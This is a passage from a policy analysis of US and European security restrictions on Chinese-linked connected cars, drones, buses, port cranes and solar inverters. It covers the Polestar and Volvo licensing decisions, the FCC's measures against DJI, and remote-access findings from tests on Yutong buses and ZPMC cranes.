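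This is one side's account, and officials may have learned something later that changed their minds. But the conditions Polestar was willing to discuss look much like those Commerce had said it might accept. The final rule lists cybersecurity standards, audits, extra reporting and corporate governance controls as possible ways to manage the risk. Polestar was open to independent cybersecurity assessments, audits and reporting requirements, and to discussing where it stores data and who can access it. If those measures were inadequate for Polestar, other applicants would benefit from knowing why.

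Polestar said in June that it would not appeal. Under the rule, appeals go to the under secretary, who had reportedly raised the company's hopes. In the August letter, Polestar called its different treatment from Volvo "contrary to law" but said it was concentrating on getting an explanation. The Ralls ruling might not help Polestar in court, because the company wants permission for future sales and has no completed purchase to protect.

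Commercial reasons may also have made Polestar less willing to fight. The United States accounted for 6 percent of its first-quarter sales and Europe for 78 percent, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company lost $383 million that quarter. In a $25 million lawsuit, some of its dealers accuse Polestar of rigging its own ban, according to Carscoops' *$25M Dealer Lawsuit Says Polestar Rigged Its Own US Ban* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *Polestar Wanted To Leave The U.S. Anyway Before Regulatory Ban*, also reports the claim that the exit was deliberate. The decision not to appeal fits this claim, but the offers of audits don't. However, the main account of those offers comes from a letter that Polestar wrote to its dealers after the refusal, when it had reason to show that it had tried.

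Polestar said it would keep selling existing Polestar 3 and Polestar 4 cars in the United States and keep its service network open, while concentrating on Europe. The ban was still in place in October, when Reuters' *EV maker Polestar logs slightly higher quarterly sales as U.S. ban looms* (2026) reported a small rise in worldwide sales. In its third-quarter results in November, Polestar (2026) said US regulation and competition were straining its finances and announced cost cuts.

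### Why Volvo got a licence

On May 26, a month before Polestar was refused authorization, Volvo Cars (2026) announced that it had received its own. The company said this followed "constructive discussions" with US officials about its governance, technology and data security. It confirmed that it needed the authorization because of its ownership structure, and that its US models must still meet the rule's requirements. The authorization therefore seems to lift the ban triggered by Geely's ownership while leaving the restrictions on Chinese software and hardware in place. Volvo has not published the conditions, if there are any.

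The cars do not obviously explain the different outcomes. The Polestar 3 uses the same software as the Volvo EX90 and much of the same hardware, and both are built on the same line in South Carolina. But Polestar also sells other models, and Commerce may have had concerns about those.

Differences between the companies are a more plausible explanation. Polestar has needed repeated injections of capital from Geely and its chairman, Li Shufu, so officials might reasonably think Polestar is less able than Volvo to resist its owner. Volvo is listed in Stockholm and could perhaps offer more independent governance, but Polestar is also listed, on Nasdaq, and Volvo has three plants and a research center in China.

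Volvo also matters far more to the US economy. It has invested over $1.3 billion in South Carolina, where it says it has created more than 2,000 jobs, and its 281 US dealers employ about 11,500 people. Refusing Volvo would therefore have done much more economic harm, although its investment and jobs have no bearing on who can access a car's software. The department has not explained either decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials gave any weight to the economic effects.

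### Ford's American code in a Chinese factory

Nobody suspects Ford of being under Chinese control, but it builds the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV, in China and sells it in the United States. Ford says the car's software is written in the United States and installed in China, which is enough to require government approval. In June 2026 the company confirmed that it had asked for permission to keep importing the car, according to *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

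The rule bans covered software that a company under Chinese jurisdiction has supplied, as well as software it has designed, developed or manufactured. In one example, a Chinese contract manufacturer assembles cars for a US brand and installs the software and communications hardware. The bureau treats the Chinese firm as the supplier of both, even though its factory is in a third country. Owning a Chinese subsidiary does not make a US parent Chinese-controlled, but the rule can still ban what the subsidiary installs.

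There is a security case for this, because a factory that loads software could load an altered version that would be hard to spot from the outside. The risk is narrower than with a Chinese-designed system, though, because Ford holds the original code and can compare it with what is in the finished cars, or reinstall it after they arrive. A licence could require either step. Since the risk depends so much on these steps, Ford's request is a good candidate for individual treatment.

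Ford's request was pending in June, and the company needed an answer by January 2027, when it expected to start importing 2027 models. Commerce publishes neither applications nor decisions, so the public would normally learn the outcome from Ford. General Motors, which builds the Buick Envision in China and plans to move production to Kansas in 2028, would not say whether it had applied.

The tiremaker Pirelli warned that the rule might ban one of its products because the company has a large Chinese shareholder. The Italian government responded by limiting how many directors that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said in May that it would start making the product in the United States. Under a test based on control, reducing a shareholder's rights can change whether a company counts as Chinese-controlled, even if the shareholder keeps all its shares.

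### Waymo's Chinese-built vans

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, buys vans that Geely's Zeekr brand builds in China and fits them with its own driving system. The rule also bans Chinese-controlled companies from running robotaxi services in the United States without a licence, but that ban does not apply to Waymo because it is an American company. In one of the rule's examples, a Chinese-controlled firm that buys cars from a US maker, adds driving software and offers rides needs a licence because of who controls it.

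Waymo probably has a manufacturer's duties, because the rule counts installing an automated driving system as manufacturing. Its own driving software is not Chinese, so the remaining question is the van. A van that arrives without any wireless equipment would fall outside the import ban on connected cars, and Waymo could then install its own modem. If the van arrived with a working Chinese communications system, Waymo would need a licence from model year 2027 because of the software. Even American communications software could be a problem if Zeekr's factory installed it, for the same reason as with the Nautilus.

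This distinction addresses the most direct route for stealing data or sending commands, but not every hidden flaw. The bureau considered regulating six vehicle systems, including driver assistance, operating systems and battery management, but chose only two, communications and automated driving. It also excluded firmware, the software built into hardware devices. A van that connects wirelessly to Waymo's servers can therefore legally contain Chinese code in a part such as the brake controller. An attacker would still need a way to trigger a flaw in that code, and Waymo controls the connection, so the risk is much smaller than if Zeekr could update the van itself.

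### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Some members of Congress want to replace much of this discretion with a fixed ownership threshold. On July 22, 2026, the Senate commerce committee advanced the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would write most of the existing restrictions into law and extend them to Iran and North Korea. Under the bill, a vehicle could be banned if Chinese entities, alone or in combination, own or control more than 15 percent of its manufacturer, according to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026).

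Volvo and Polestar are both far above the bill's 15 percent line, and Mercedes-Benz could be above it too. Two of Mercedes-Benz's shareholders, Li Shufu of Geely and BAIC, the state-owned group whose subsidiary Foton received TuSimple's data, have each held roughly a tenth of the company. The bill adds their stakes together, for a total of about 20 percent. Under the current rule, these stakes matter only if they carry enough power over the company, so Commerce would have to look at voting rights, board seats and any agreement between the two shareholders.

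Adding the stakes together makes sense if the shareholders act in concert or if Beijing can direct both. It also means a listed carmaker could cross the ownership threshold because of share purchases it cannot prevent.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, warned that the bill needed substantial revision and would struggle to become law unless its supporters narrowed it. Senators had disagreed over whether it would cover European carmakers and raise costs for American electric vehicle makers. Its lead sponsor, the Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno, argued that the United States must not "cede this entire industry to the Chinese" and called the alternative "industrial suicide".

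Moreno's argument is more about competition than surveillance. It supports keeping out cars from Chinese manufacturers that might undercut American ones, but it does little to justify banning Mercedes-Benz, a German competitor with Chinese minority shareholders. Evidence that those shareholders could influence the company's software or data would be a better reason for a ban, but a 15 percent ownership threshold does not require such evidence.

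The committee's vote allows the full Senate to consider the bill. To become law, the bill must pass both the Senate and the House and be signed by the President. If that has not happened when this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### A fixed line or individual licences

A fixed ownership threshold would give companies certainty. Polestar spent a year answering questions without learning what would satisfy the department, and a carmaker building a new factory needs to know years in advance whether it can sell the cars. A threshold would also treat two Geely brands alike and leave less room for lobbying by companies with many American jobs or by their rivals. Officials could enforce it mainly from share registers, though holding companies and nominees can hide the real owner.

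Commerce's objection about evasion still has force. An investor with 14 percent and a secret agreement to direct the company is more dangerous than a passive fund with 16 percent, and a special share of 1 percent can matter more than either. The bill covers control as well as ownership, which may help, but officials must then judge again who controls a company, and the rule loses some of its certainty.

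Officials worry about access to the cars, and individual licences let them examine it directly. They can ask who holds the update keys, where the recordings go and whether an outside auditor can verify this. Licensing also gives companies a reason to improve their defenses. A carmaker in Pirelli's position could not get below a 15 percent ownership threshold by restricting its Chinese shareholder's board rights, because the shareholder would still own the same shares.

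The drawback, as with TuSimple's agreement, is that the government has to keep checking compliance with the conditions. If it doesn't, a licence may be worse than a refusal, because customers and officials would wrongly assume the risk was under control.

The two approaches can be combined. Commerce could require companies above a low ownership threshold, say 15 percent, to apply for a licence, and then examine their systems to decide which of them get one. Mercedes-Benz would not be banned automatically, and companies would know in advance whether they need permission. Commerce would also have to publish its reasons, with business secrets and classified material removed. Polestar's complaint is mainly about the lack of an explanation, and a published decision on Volvo would have shown it what it had to match.

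## DJI and the US restrictions on foreign drones

Chinese brands sell hardly any cars in the United States, so the connected-vehicle rule mostly keeps out products that had not yet arrived, but Chinese drones have been sold there for years. DJI, a private company based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker and supplies more than half of the US commercial market, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). Since December 2025, new DJI models and most other new foreign-made drones have been unable to get approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

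### What the maker can reach

A typical consumer drone receives commands from the pilot's handheld controller and sends back video over a direct radio link that does not go through DJI's servers. The controller also has its own internet connection, usually over Wi-Fi. Its flight app uses this connection for maps, account logins and software updates, and to upload flight logs or pictures if the user chooses to. A crop-spraying drone works in much the same way, but it follows a route planned over a map of the field, so its records also describe the farm.

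Docking stations let a drone take off, land and recharge with nobody on site, while the operator sends instructions over the internet. If the operator uses the maker's cloud service, such as DJI's FlightHub 2, the maker's servers may handle the instructions as well as the recordings.

DJI can therefore access whatever the app sends to its servers, and it can change the software through updates. Updates give it more power, because they could change what the app sends or stop a drone from taking off. Users can protect themselves by keeping the controller offline, but then they miss security fixes. DJI also offers a setting called Local Data Mode, which is meant to stop the flight app from sending user data over the internet.

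Thousands of police forces, farms and hobbyists fly DJI drones separately, whereas a single operator directs a fleet of robotaxis. But all of these drone users get their software from DJI.

### Who depends on DJI

DJI (2026), citing its own letter to the Homeland Security secretary, says that more than 80 percent of the 1,800-plus state and local police agencies that use drones rely on DJI. The agencies use the drones for search and rescue, reconstructing accidents and recording crime scenes, and firefighters also fly them. DJI also says its products contributed $515 million to US agriculture in 2023.

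Evidence on the cost of replacing DJI drones is limited. In a December 2025 Pilot Institute survey that DJI cites, 43 percent of business users said that restrictions on DJI would hurt them extremely badly or put them out of business. The survey measures expectations, and users who feel threatened by a ban are more likely to respond. It shows that many small firms see no easy substitute, but it doesn't measure how much worse or more expensive the alternatives are.

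### Limits on government buyers

Congress first restricted the government's own purchases. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020 barred the Pentagon from buying or operating drones made in China, and the American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended the ban, with exceptions, to other federal agencies. Since December 2025, the 2023 act has also restricted the use of federal grants to buy such drones, which affects local police forces that rely on grants. These laws do not stop farmers or police forces from buying DJI drones with their own money.

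In October 2022 the Defense Department added DJI to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list. The department may not contract with listed companies, and from 2027 a broader ban will cover buying their products through third parties, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026). DJI says that because of the listing it has lost business deals and been branded a national security threat.

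DJI sued in October 2024 and lost in the district court a year later. On August 14, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back. The judges rejected DJI's claims that the department had denied it due process and had treated similar companies differently. They also accepted the public evidence that DJI had received Chinese government help linked to military-industrial planning. But the department also had to show that DJI contributes to China's defense industrial base, and the court found "no publicly stated rationale" for that conclusion. The district judge may now look for a rationale in the classified record, and DJI remains on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

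This is a modest win for DJI. The Ralls ruling entitled an owner to see the unclassified evidence against it. DJI has seen that evidence, and a court has found part of it insufficient, but the company could still lose because of documents it may never read. McNabb (2026) points out that the ruling leaves the FCC's restrictions in place, so a victory would not reopen the US market.

### The audit that Congress ordered

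Section 1709 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 gave national security agencies one year to decide whether equipment from DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker, posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency reached a decision in time, the FCC had to put the equipment on its Covered List. This put the burden on DJI, because its new products would be banned if the agencies did nothing.

DJI wrote to five agencies in March, June and December 2025 asking them to examine its drones, but none began a review, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). On December 21, two days before the deadline, a group of agencies convened by the White House issued a national security determination instead. The FCC acted on it the next day.

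The determination went much further than Section 1709 required. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces it in full. The determination covers every drone produced in a foreign country, whoever makes it, and every "critical component" produced abroad, including motors, batteries, cameras, flight controllers and their software. German drones are therefore on the list as well as Chinese ones. The same list entry also covers the communications and video equipment that Section 1709 describes, so DJI and Autel are covered on that ground too.

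The officials feared all five of the harms that come with machine fleets, apart from technology transfer. They wrote that foreign drones could collect sensitive data, that someone could access them remotely, and that a maker could disable them "at will via software updates". Their most concrete scenario was a foreign producer shutting down the drones that US public-safety agencies fly. They also worried that a foreign state might withhold updates or quietly degrade its products.

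The public evidence for these fears is general, and the determination names no flaw in any particular drone. Much of its supporting material concerns hostile uses of drones by drug cartels and Hamas, in the war in Ukraine, and in possible attacks on World Cup crowds. A cartel can fly an American drone just as easily, so this material is weak evidence against foreign manufacturers. The officials' more relevant argument is that laws in "certain" foreign countries can force companies to hand over live images or change a drone's behavior remotely. That is a reason to restrict drones from those countries, but the listing covers those from every foreign country.

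The officials' other aim, to build a US drone industry that can meet wartime demand, better explains a listing this broad. Dependence on any foreign supplier is a weakness in a war, even if the supplier is honest. No security audit of DJI would have settled this concern, because it is about where the factories are.

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Chinese and Russian drones in January 2025 under its supply-chain authority, a power from a 2019 executive order to ban or restrict technology transactions linked to foreign adversaries. It had also used this power for the connected-vehicle rule. It withdrew its draft restrictions in January 2026, after the FCC had taken broader action.

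### How a ban on approvals works

After the listing, owners could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could keep selling models the FCC had already approved, according to FCC guidance (FCC, 2025). But a company often needs a new approval even for minor changes to its equipment (Holland & Knight, 2025). A maker that cannot get one can only keep selling the old design, so its range gradually becomes outdated.

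In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list of vetted models, as well as products that meet the domestic-content test in federal purchasing rules. Those exemptions now run until January 1, 2028. The FCC exempted toy drones in June. Other makers, including foreign companies, can apply for a conditional approval, which lasts only as long as the maker keeps to an approved plan for moving production to the United States.

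The FCC then turned to drones already on sale. Under a procedure it adopted in October 2025, it can stop imports and sales of an approved product without withdrawing the approval, so existing owners can keep using it. In July it proposed to use this power against nine companies, including Xaircraft, a Guangzhou maker of agricultural drones. *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, also describes revocations in which the commission never announced which models were affected.

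A broader proposal followed on July 21. The FCC (2026) suggested ending imports and sales of foreign "military-grade" drones 180 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register. It would cover drones that:

- weigh 55 pounds or more at takeoff
- can spray pesticides
- carry thermal cameras
- carry lidar, which measures distance with a laser
- fly in coordinated swarms, including light shows
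- incorporate defense articles

The restriction would also cover docking stations. It was the first the bureau had organized around what a drone can do, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Extends Trusted-Drone Exemptions, Opens Path to Broader Import Bans*.

A test based on a drone's capabilities reflects the danger better than one based on its origin, because a heavy sprayer can do more harm than a camera drone. But the proposal still applies only to foreign products, and civilian users pay for the capabilities it names. Police use thermal cameras to search for missing people, farmers need sprayers, and inspectors use lidar and docks to survey power lines and pipelines.

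The FCC tentatively concluded that the economic effects would be minor. It reasoned that most drone pilots are hobbyists, who rarely fly military-grade machines, and that US manufacturers are stronger at the expensive end of the market. The first point is doubtful because the proposal counts any drone with a lidar sensor as military-grade. TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* reports that this would include the Air 3S and the Mini 5 Pro, consumer drones that use lidar to avoid obstacles. To support the second point, the commission listed company announcements, such as a $3.5 billion expansion plan by the US drone maker Skydio. These announcements are evidence of investment in American production, but they don't show that a fire department can buy an equivalent drone today at a similar price. The commission asked commenters whether domestic alternatives exist.

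### An American company with a Chinese design

American ownership does not exempt a company from these rules. Anzu Robotics is a US company, but its drones reportedly use technology licensed from DJI, and Section 1709 covers companies that license technology from the firms it names. Anzu's drones would be covered even without the license because they are made in Malaysia.

The FCC opened an investigation in May 2026, and Anzu replied in a confidential filing in July. On August 10, the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026) proposed to end imports and sales of Anzu's approved models. The notice relies on public reporting about the licence and on Anzu's website for the factory's location.

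There is a fair argument for looking past the owner, because a drone with an American label may have the same hidden flaws as the original if DJI's engineers write the firmware. But the risk also depends on who can change the software after sale. A licensee that reviews the code, signs its own updates and runs its own servers has closed the most direct route into the drones. The proposal against Anzu does not depend on whether Anzu has taken these steps.

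### What the technical tests found

In 2023 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research center in Germany published a study of DroneID, a signal that DJI drones broadcast so that the authorities can locate a drone and its pilot. The team decoded the signal and found that it was unencrypted, so anyone with suitable equipment could locate the pilot. They also found 16 software flaws by sending malformed commands to several models. An attacker could trigger 14 of the flaws through the pilot's phone, and some of the flaws could crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed the flaws after the team reported them.

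In 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv found that DJI's GO 4 app for Android phones could download and install software without going through Google's app store, which screens apps. DJI said the feature replaced unofficial copies of the app whose safety limits had been removed. No one showed that DJI had misused it, but officials worry about a company being able to install code on its customers' phones with no outside check.

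DJI relies mainly on tests that it commissioned or took part in. sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) compares the older reports with DJI's descriptions of them. It is an unsigned critique by a penetration tester, someone companies hire to attack their systems.

| Test | What the testers examined | Main result | What DJI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kivu, 2018 | Four consumer drones and the GO 4 app, in the United States only | Users control what the drones collect and send; no automatic upload of pictures or flight logs | Fixed vulnerabilities that Kivu reported during the study |
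| Interior Department, 2019 | A special "Government Edition" of two models | Approval for non-sensitive data only, as an interim measure | Built the edition after an earlier test found a data leak |
| Booz Allen, 2020 | Drones including a Government Edition model | The model contacted DJI's ordinary servers and downloaded ordinary firmware | Issued updates that fixed both problems; other weaknesses were outside the retest |
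| FTI, 2020 and 2024 | Network traffic, seen from the United States | DJI's own traffic stayed in the country; some traffic to other companies went to Germany and Ireland | No change reported |

The critic complains that DJI presents narrow results as a general guarantee. For example, Kivu, which worked for DJI's law firm, concluded only that users control certain data settings, but DJI says on its website that Kivu found the company "capable of protecting users' personal data". Three of the certificates on the same web page are for a robot vacuum cleaner. The critic acknowledges that none of the documents shows DJI stealing data or planting a backdoor.

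The newest test, described in OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026), is stronger than earlier ones. The US security firm spent five months testing two DJI drones, the Air 3S for consumers and the Matrice 4E for businesses. DJI authorized the work, but OnDefend bought the Air 3S drones without telling the company and took the Matrice 4E drones from dealers' stock, so DJI could not supply specially prepared units. The testers captured the traffic leaving the controllers before, during and after flights. They also took the drones apart, searched for hidden radio signals, and tried to break into the controllers and to jam or forge the control signal.

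OnDefend found no data going to servers outside the United States, no sign of a backdoor and no workable way to hijack a drone. It recorded ten low-risk flaws and 13 minor observations. One was a default Wi-Fi password shared between devices. DJI fixed that during the test and said it was working on the rest. Local Data Mode kept user data from leaving through the flight app, but the controller's operating system and other apps could still connect to the internet. OnDefend advised operators who want complete isolation to switch off the controller's network connection as well.

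The critic goes too far in treating this traffic as proof against DJI's old promise that the Government Edition could never share data, because OnDefend tested different products and found no user data in the flight app's traffic.

Two other limits of OnDefend's tests matter more. First, some of the connections went to US servers in the content delivery networks of Alibaba and Tencent, both Chinese companies, and a server's location does not show who can read its data. Second, the testers' failure to alter the controllers' firmware showed that outsiders would find it hard, but DJI writes and signs the firmware, so it can change it without breaking in. Testing a drone as sold cannot rule out a harmful update later, and OnDefend recommends testing each major firmware release and checking the software every one to three months.

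The US government has published little technical evidence in reply. Its main guidance, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued in January 2024, cites Chinese laws that can compel companies to share data and the many ways a drone connects to other systems, but reports no tests of DJI drones. Brian Harrell, a former Homeland Security official, argues similarly in Security Management's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* that Chinese-made drones bring risk wherever people use them. The guidance and the OnDefend results can both be right, because the way two DJI drones behaved over five months doesn't show what the Chinese government could make the company do.

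### DJI's case against the FCC

DJI has used the OnDefend results to argue that its listing lacks technical support. It asked the FCC to reconsider in January 2026, and in February it took the dispute to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. In its petition, DJI (2026) argues that the commission exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. Tom's Hardware's *Independent cyber audit finds zero malware or backdoors in DJI drones* values the dispute at $1.56 billion.

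The FCC (2026) responded that the court must dismiss the case as premature, because FCC staff made the listing and DJI must first take its complaint to the full commission. DJI opposed the motion in April. In May it met with FCC officials to discuss the OnDefend report, and the agency then invited public comments on the report until August 28 (*Opportunity for Comment on Ex Parte Filing by SZ DJI Technology*, 2026). The technical debate that Congress had scheduled for 2025 began about six months after the ban.

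Even if the evidence fully supported DJI, the restrictions might remain. The commission says it has no discretion once national security agencies make a determination, and so cannot weigh the OnDefend results against their judgment. DJI would need to change the agencies' minds or persuade a court that the procedure was unlawful.

### A list compared with a forced sale

An ownership review could not have replaced the US restrictions, because DJI mostly exports drones that it designs and builds in China. Even if the government ordered DJI to sell its US sales office, engineers in Shenzhen would still write the drones' software updates.

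Where a sale is possible, it deals with machines already in use, because a new owner who takes over the signing keys, the servers and the software team controls every existing machine from that day. The Covered List stops only new models, so the drones that police already fly stay connected to DJI for as long as they last. The list therefore does little to protect against the scenario that officials described most vividly, in which a foreign maker disables the drones of public-safety agencies. It should reduce dependence on DJI over several years, but in the meantime agencies may keep old drones longer because they cannot easily replace them.

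Placement on the list also requires less proof than the CFIUS risk test, which looks at a particular investor. Even a drone maker with a spotless record stays on the list until it receives an exemption.

The Interior Department's 2019 arrangement was a third option, closer to the conditions that CFIUS negotiates. It required a version of the drone with Local Data Mode permanently on, no Wi-Fi, no over-the-air updates, and new testing before any software change. These terms limited the maker's access, whoever owned the company. They also needed constant checking. Within a year, Booz Allen found a Government Edition drone downloading ordinary DJI firmware over the internet.

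## Tests for remote access in buses, port cranes and solar inverters

The tests of DJI's drones mostly measured the data the products sent out. Investigators looking at Chinese-built buses, port cranes and solar inverters worried more about remote commands, because a command that stops a bus or cuts off a power supply does immediate harm.

News reports often say that a manufacturer "can switch off" such equipment. That phrase combines four claims that each need their own evidence: that a remote channel into the machine exists, that the maker disclosed it to the buyer, that signals sent through it can change what the machine physically does, and that someone has used it to do harm.

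| Equipment | Remote channel exists? | Maker disclosed it? | Can change physical behavior? | Used to do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yutong bus tested in Norway | Yes, over the mobile network | Yes, but its reach is in dispute | Probably, though nobody has reported a shutdown | No known case |
| ZPMC port cranes in the US | Yes, modems on some cranes | Not in the contracts that Congress examined | Not shown in public | No known case |
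| Solar inverters with unlisted radios | Yes, according to anonymous sources | No, according to the same sources | Not shown in public | No known case |
| Solar inverters disabled in November 2024 | Yes | Unclear | Yes, they stopped working | Yes, apparently over a commercial dispute |

This equipment can be accessed remotely, but none of it relies on AI to act by itself the way a robotaxi does. Yutong's buses have human drivers (Fortune, 2025), people operate most of the cranes, and inverters follow fixed electrical rules.

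### The Norwegian bus test

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses in 2025, a new model from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The testers drove both into a disused mine, where the rock blocks outside signals, making it easier to see what the buses transmit. They wanted to know whether the buses could be used for surveillance and whether a supplier could interfere with them.

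Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong can reach each bus directly to update its software and diagnose faults. The connection runs over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and extends to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could therefore, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The testers also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong uses, which the platform's provider fixed after the testers reported them. Until then, others besides Yutong may also have been able to misuse the channel.

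Ruter has not reported stopping a bus this way, although Fortune wrote that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". A remote shutdown is plausible, because whoever can rewrite the software that manages a battery can probably make it cut the power. But Ruter's testers may not have been able to demonstrate one without Yutong's cooperation or its signing keys.

The VDL bus had no over-the-air updates, which was the main difference between the two vehicles. This is weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and Dutch manufacturers, because Ruter compared a new bus with an older one. Newer European models also have over-the-air updates. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* gives the Mercedes eIntouro as an example.

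In 2025 Ruter wrote that the cameras had no internet connection, so there was no risk of the buses sending out pictures. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026), which the company updated in June, states that the cameras do transmit images over the internet, but through a retrofitted system that sends them only to the bus operators. The correction is not evidence of spying by Yutong, but it means that Ruter's 2025 assurance about the cameras was too strong and that outside suppliers can add remote connections to a bus after it leaves the factory.

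### Yutong's reply

Yutong told the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung that remote control of its buses was "technically impossible". It said that no physical connection links the telematics unit, which handles outside communication, to the steering, propulsion or brakes. Yutong also said that it updates software only with the operator's approval, that updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, and that it keeps European vehicle data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

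Part of Yutong's account fits Ruter's findings. Ruter never suggested that someone in China could steer a bus, and a bus can lose power without anyone controlling its brakes or steering. The companies contradict each other about the power supply. Ruter found that the connection reaches the power supply's control system, while Yutong says updates are too limited to affect vehicle control. Neither has published wiring diagrams or update files that would settle this. Operator approval also offers less protection if the operator cannot inspect what it approves.

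### Follow-up in Norway, Denmark and Britain

Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, wrote in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, published on August 19, 2026, that remote update access could be a vulnerability in any modern bus, whatever its country of origin or type of engine. It also thought Chinese actors were unlikely to launch a direct cyberattack on their own vehicle brands.

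The ministry was more concerned about dependence. It cited an estimate from the Norwegian road authority that, without new measures, about 60 percent of the country's buses in 2033 will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. In a crisis, a single attack on a supplier, or a single government's decision to withhold parts and service, could take much of the fleet out of use when Norway needed it to evacuate civilians or move soldiers. This concern does not depend on Ruter's test, and the ministry wrote that it would need to reduce the concentration whatever further technical work found.

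Officials proposed guidance telling counties to obtain a substantial share of their buses from countries that cooperate with Norway on security. They also proposed letting counties depart from the zero-emission requirement for city buses when security requires it. The proposal contains no ban, and comments were due by November 19. The transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, said it was important that Norway not become too dependent on one supplier or one country, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026).

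In Denmark, Movia, which buys bus services for 45 municipalities and two regions, asked the national civil protection agency about Chinese buses two months before Ruter published. In a letter attached to Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), a briefing from Copenhagen's finance administration, the agency reported no known case of anyone remotely deactivating an electric bus. It rated the general threat of cyber espionage against transport as very high but knew of no specific threat from Chinese buses. It noted that anyone on a public street could photograph much of what a bus records. It advised checking whether an attacker could hit part or all of the fleet at once through a compromised component that many buses share.

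Movia then commissioned the consultancy EY and released its assessment in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, Movia found no documented reason in the assessment to single out Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk. Yutong's answers and paperwork matched every requirement in the software-update category. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and tested no buses, so its work does not show whether the connection Ruter found reaches the power supply.

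British officials also began an inquiry with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to heise online's *Investigation*. In March 2026 a transport minister, Simon Lightwood, told Parliament that the inquiry was still under way. In his answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026), he cited two regulations that Britain introduced in November 2025. They require manufacturers to manage cyber threats to their vehicles, document software updates and keep the user informed. These rules make remote access safer and more visible, but they let manufacturers keep it.

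### Modems on port cranes

Ship-to-shore cranes lift containers on and off ships. Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a Chinese state-owned company, made roughly 80 percent of those at US ports, according to SecurityWeek's *House Report Shows Chinese Cranes a Security Risk to US Ports*.

Two committees of the House of Representatives put their concerns to ZPMC in March 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to DHS on CCP-Backed Company Operating at U.S. Ports* (2024), and published a 51-page report that September. They had found cranes with cellular modems that the ports had not requested and that did not appear in the contracts. ZPMC had also repeatedly asked for remote access to cranes, according to Axios' *Why China hawks care so much about cranes* (2024).

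The committees called the modems a significant backdoor, but wrote that they "were intended for the collection of usage data on certain equipment". The Record noted that the committees did not say exactly what the devices were. The danger depends on what a modem is connected to. One that reads a motor's running hours can reveal how busy a port is, while one that shares a network with the crane's controller might let an intruder stop the crane. In March 2024 the Wall Street Journal quoted a committee aide who said that some modems had active connections to the cranes' operating components. The committees published no test in which anyone moved or halted a crane through a modem.

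Nobody has established who installed them, either. ZPMC denied responsibility in an April 2024 letter, and the Houston Herald reported that the committees conceded the installer's identity, "while likely ZPMC, remains unclear". Other suppliers had access to the cranes. The Blaze reported that many contracts let outside contractors send critical components to ZPMC for installation, and that the Swiss-based engineering group ABB made some of the devices on the cranes.

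ZPMC damaged its case by telling the committees that it could not answer their questions in writing without consulting the Chinese government. This is not evidence of sabotage, but it supports the argument that Beijing can interfere in a Chinese supplier's dealings with its customers. Such interference matters to a port that finds an unexplained modem and needs its supplier to explain it.

By early 2024, Coast Guard cyber teams had already examined 92 of the more than 200 Chinese-made cranes at US ports. In February that year the Coast Guard issued a security directive to the ports and terminals that own or operate the cranes, and in November it issued another with further requirements. It restricts the text of both directives, so outsiders cannot judge whether the measures match the problem. The American Association of Port Authorities, an industry group, said at the time that it knew of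 no security breach through a crane at a US port. The government still considers the wider threat current. The Maritime Administration's *Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026) replaced the agency's 2025 advisory to the industry.

### Solar inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. It also controls how much power to feed in and when to disconnect. Owners and manufacturers commonly connect to inverters over the internet for maintenance, and utilities usually put a firewall between the inverters and the internet.

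In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Even if a utility's firewall blocked every connection to China, an inverter with an undocumented cellular radio could bypass it by connecting through a mobile tower.

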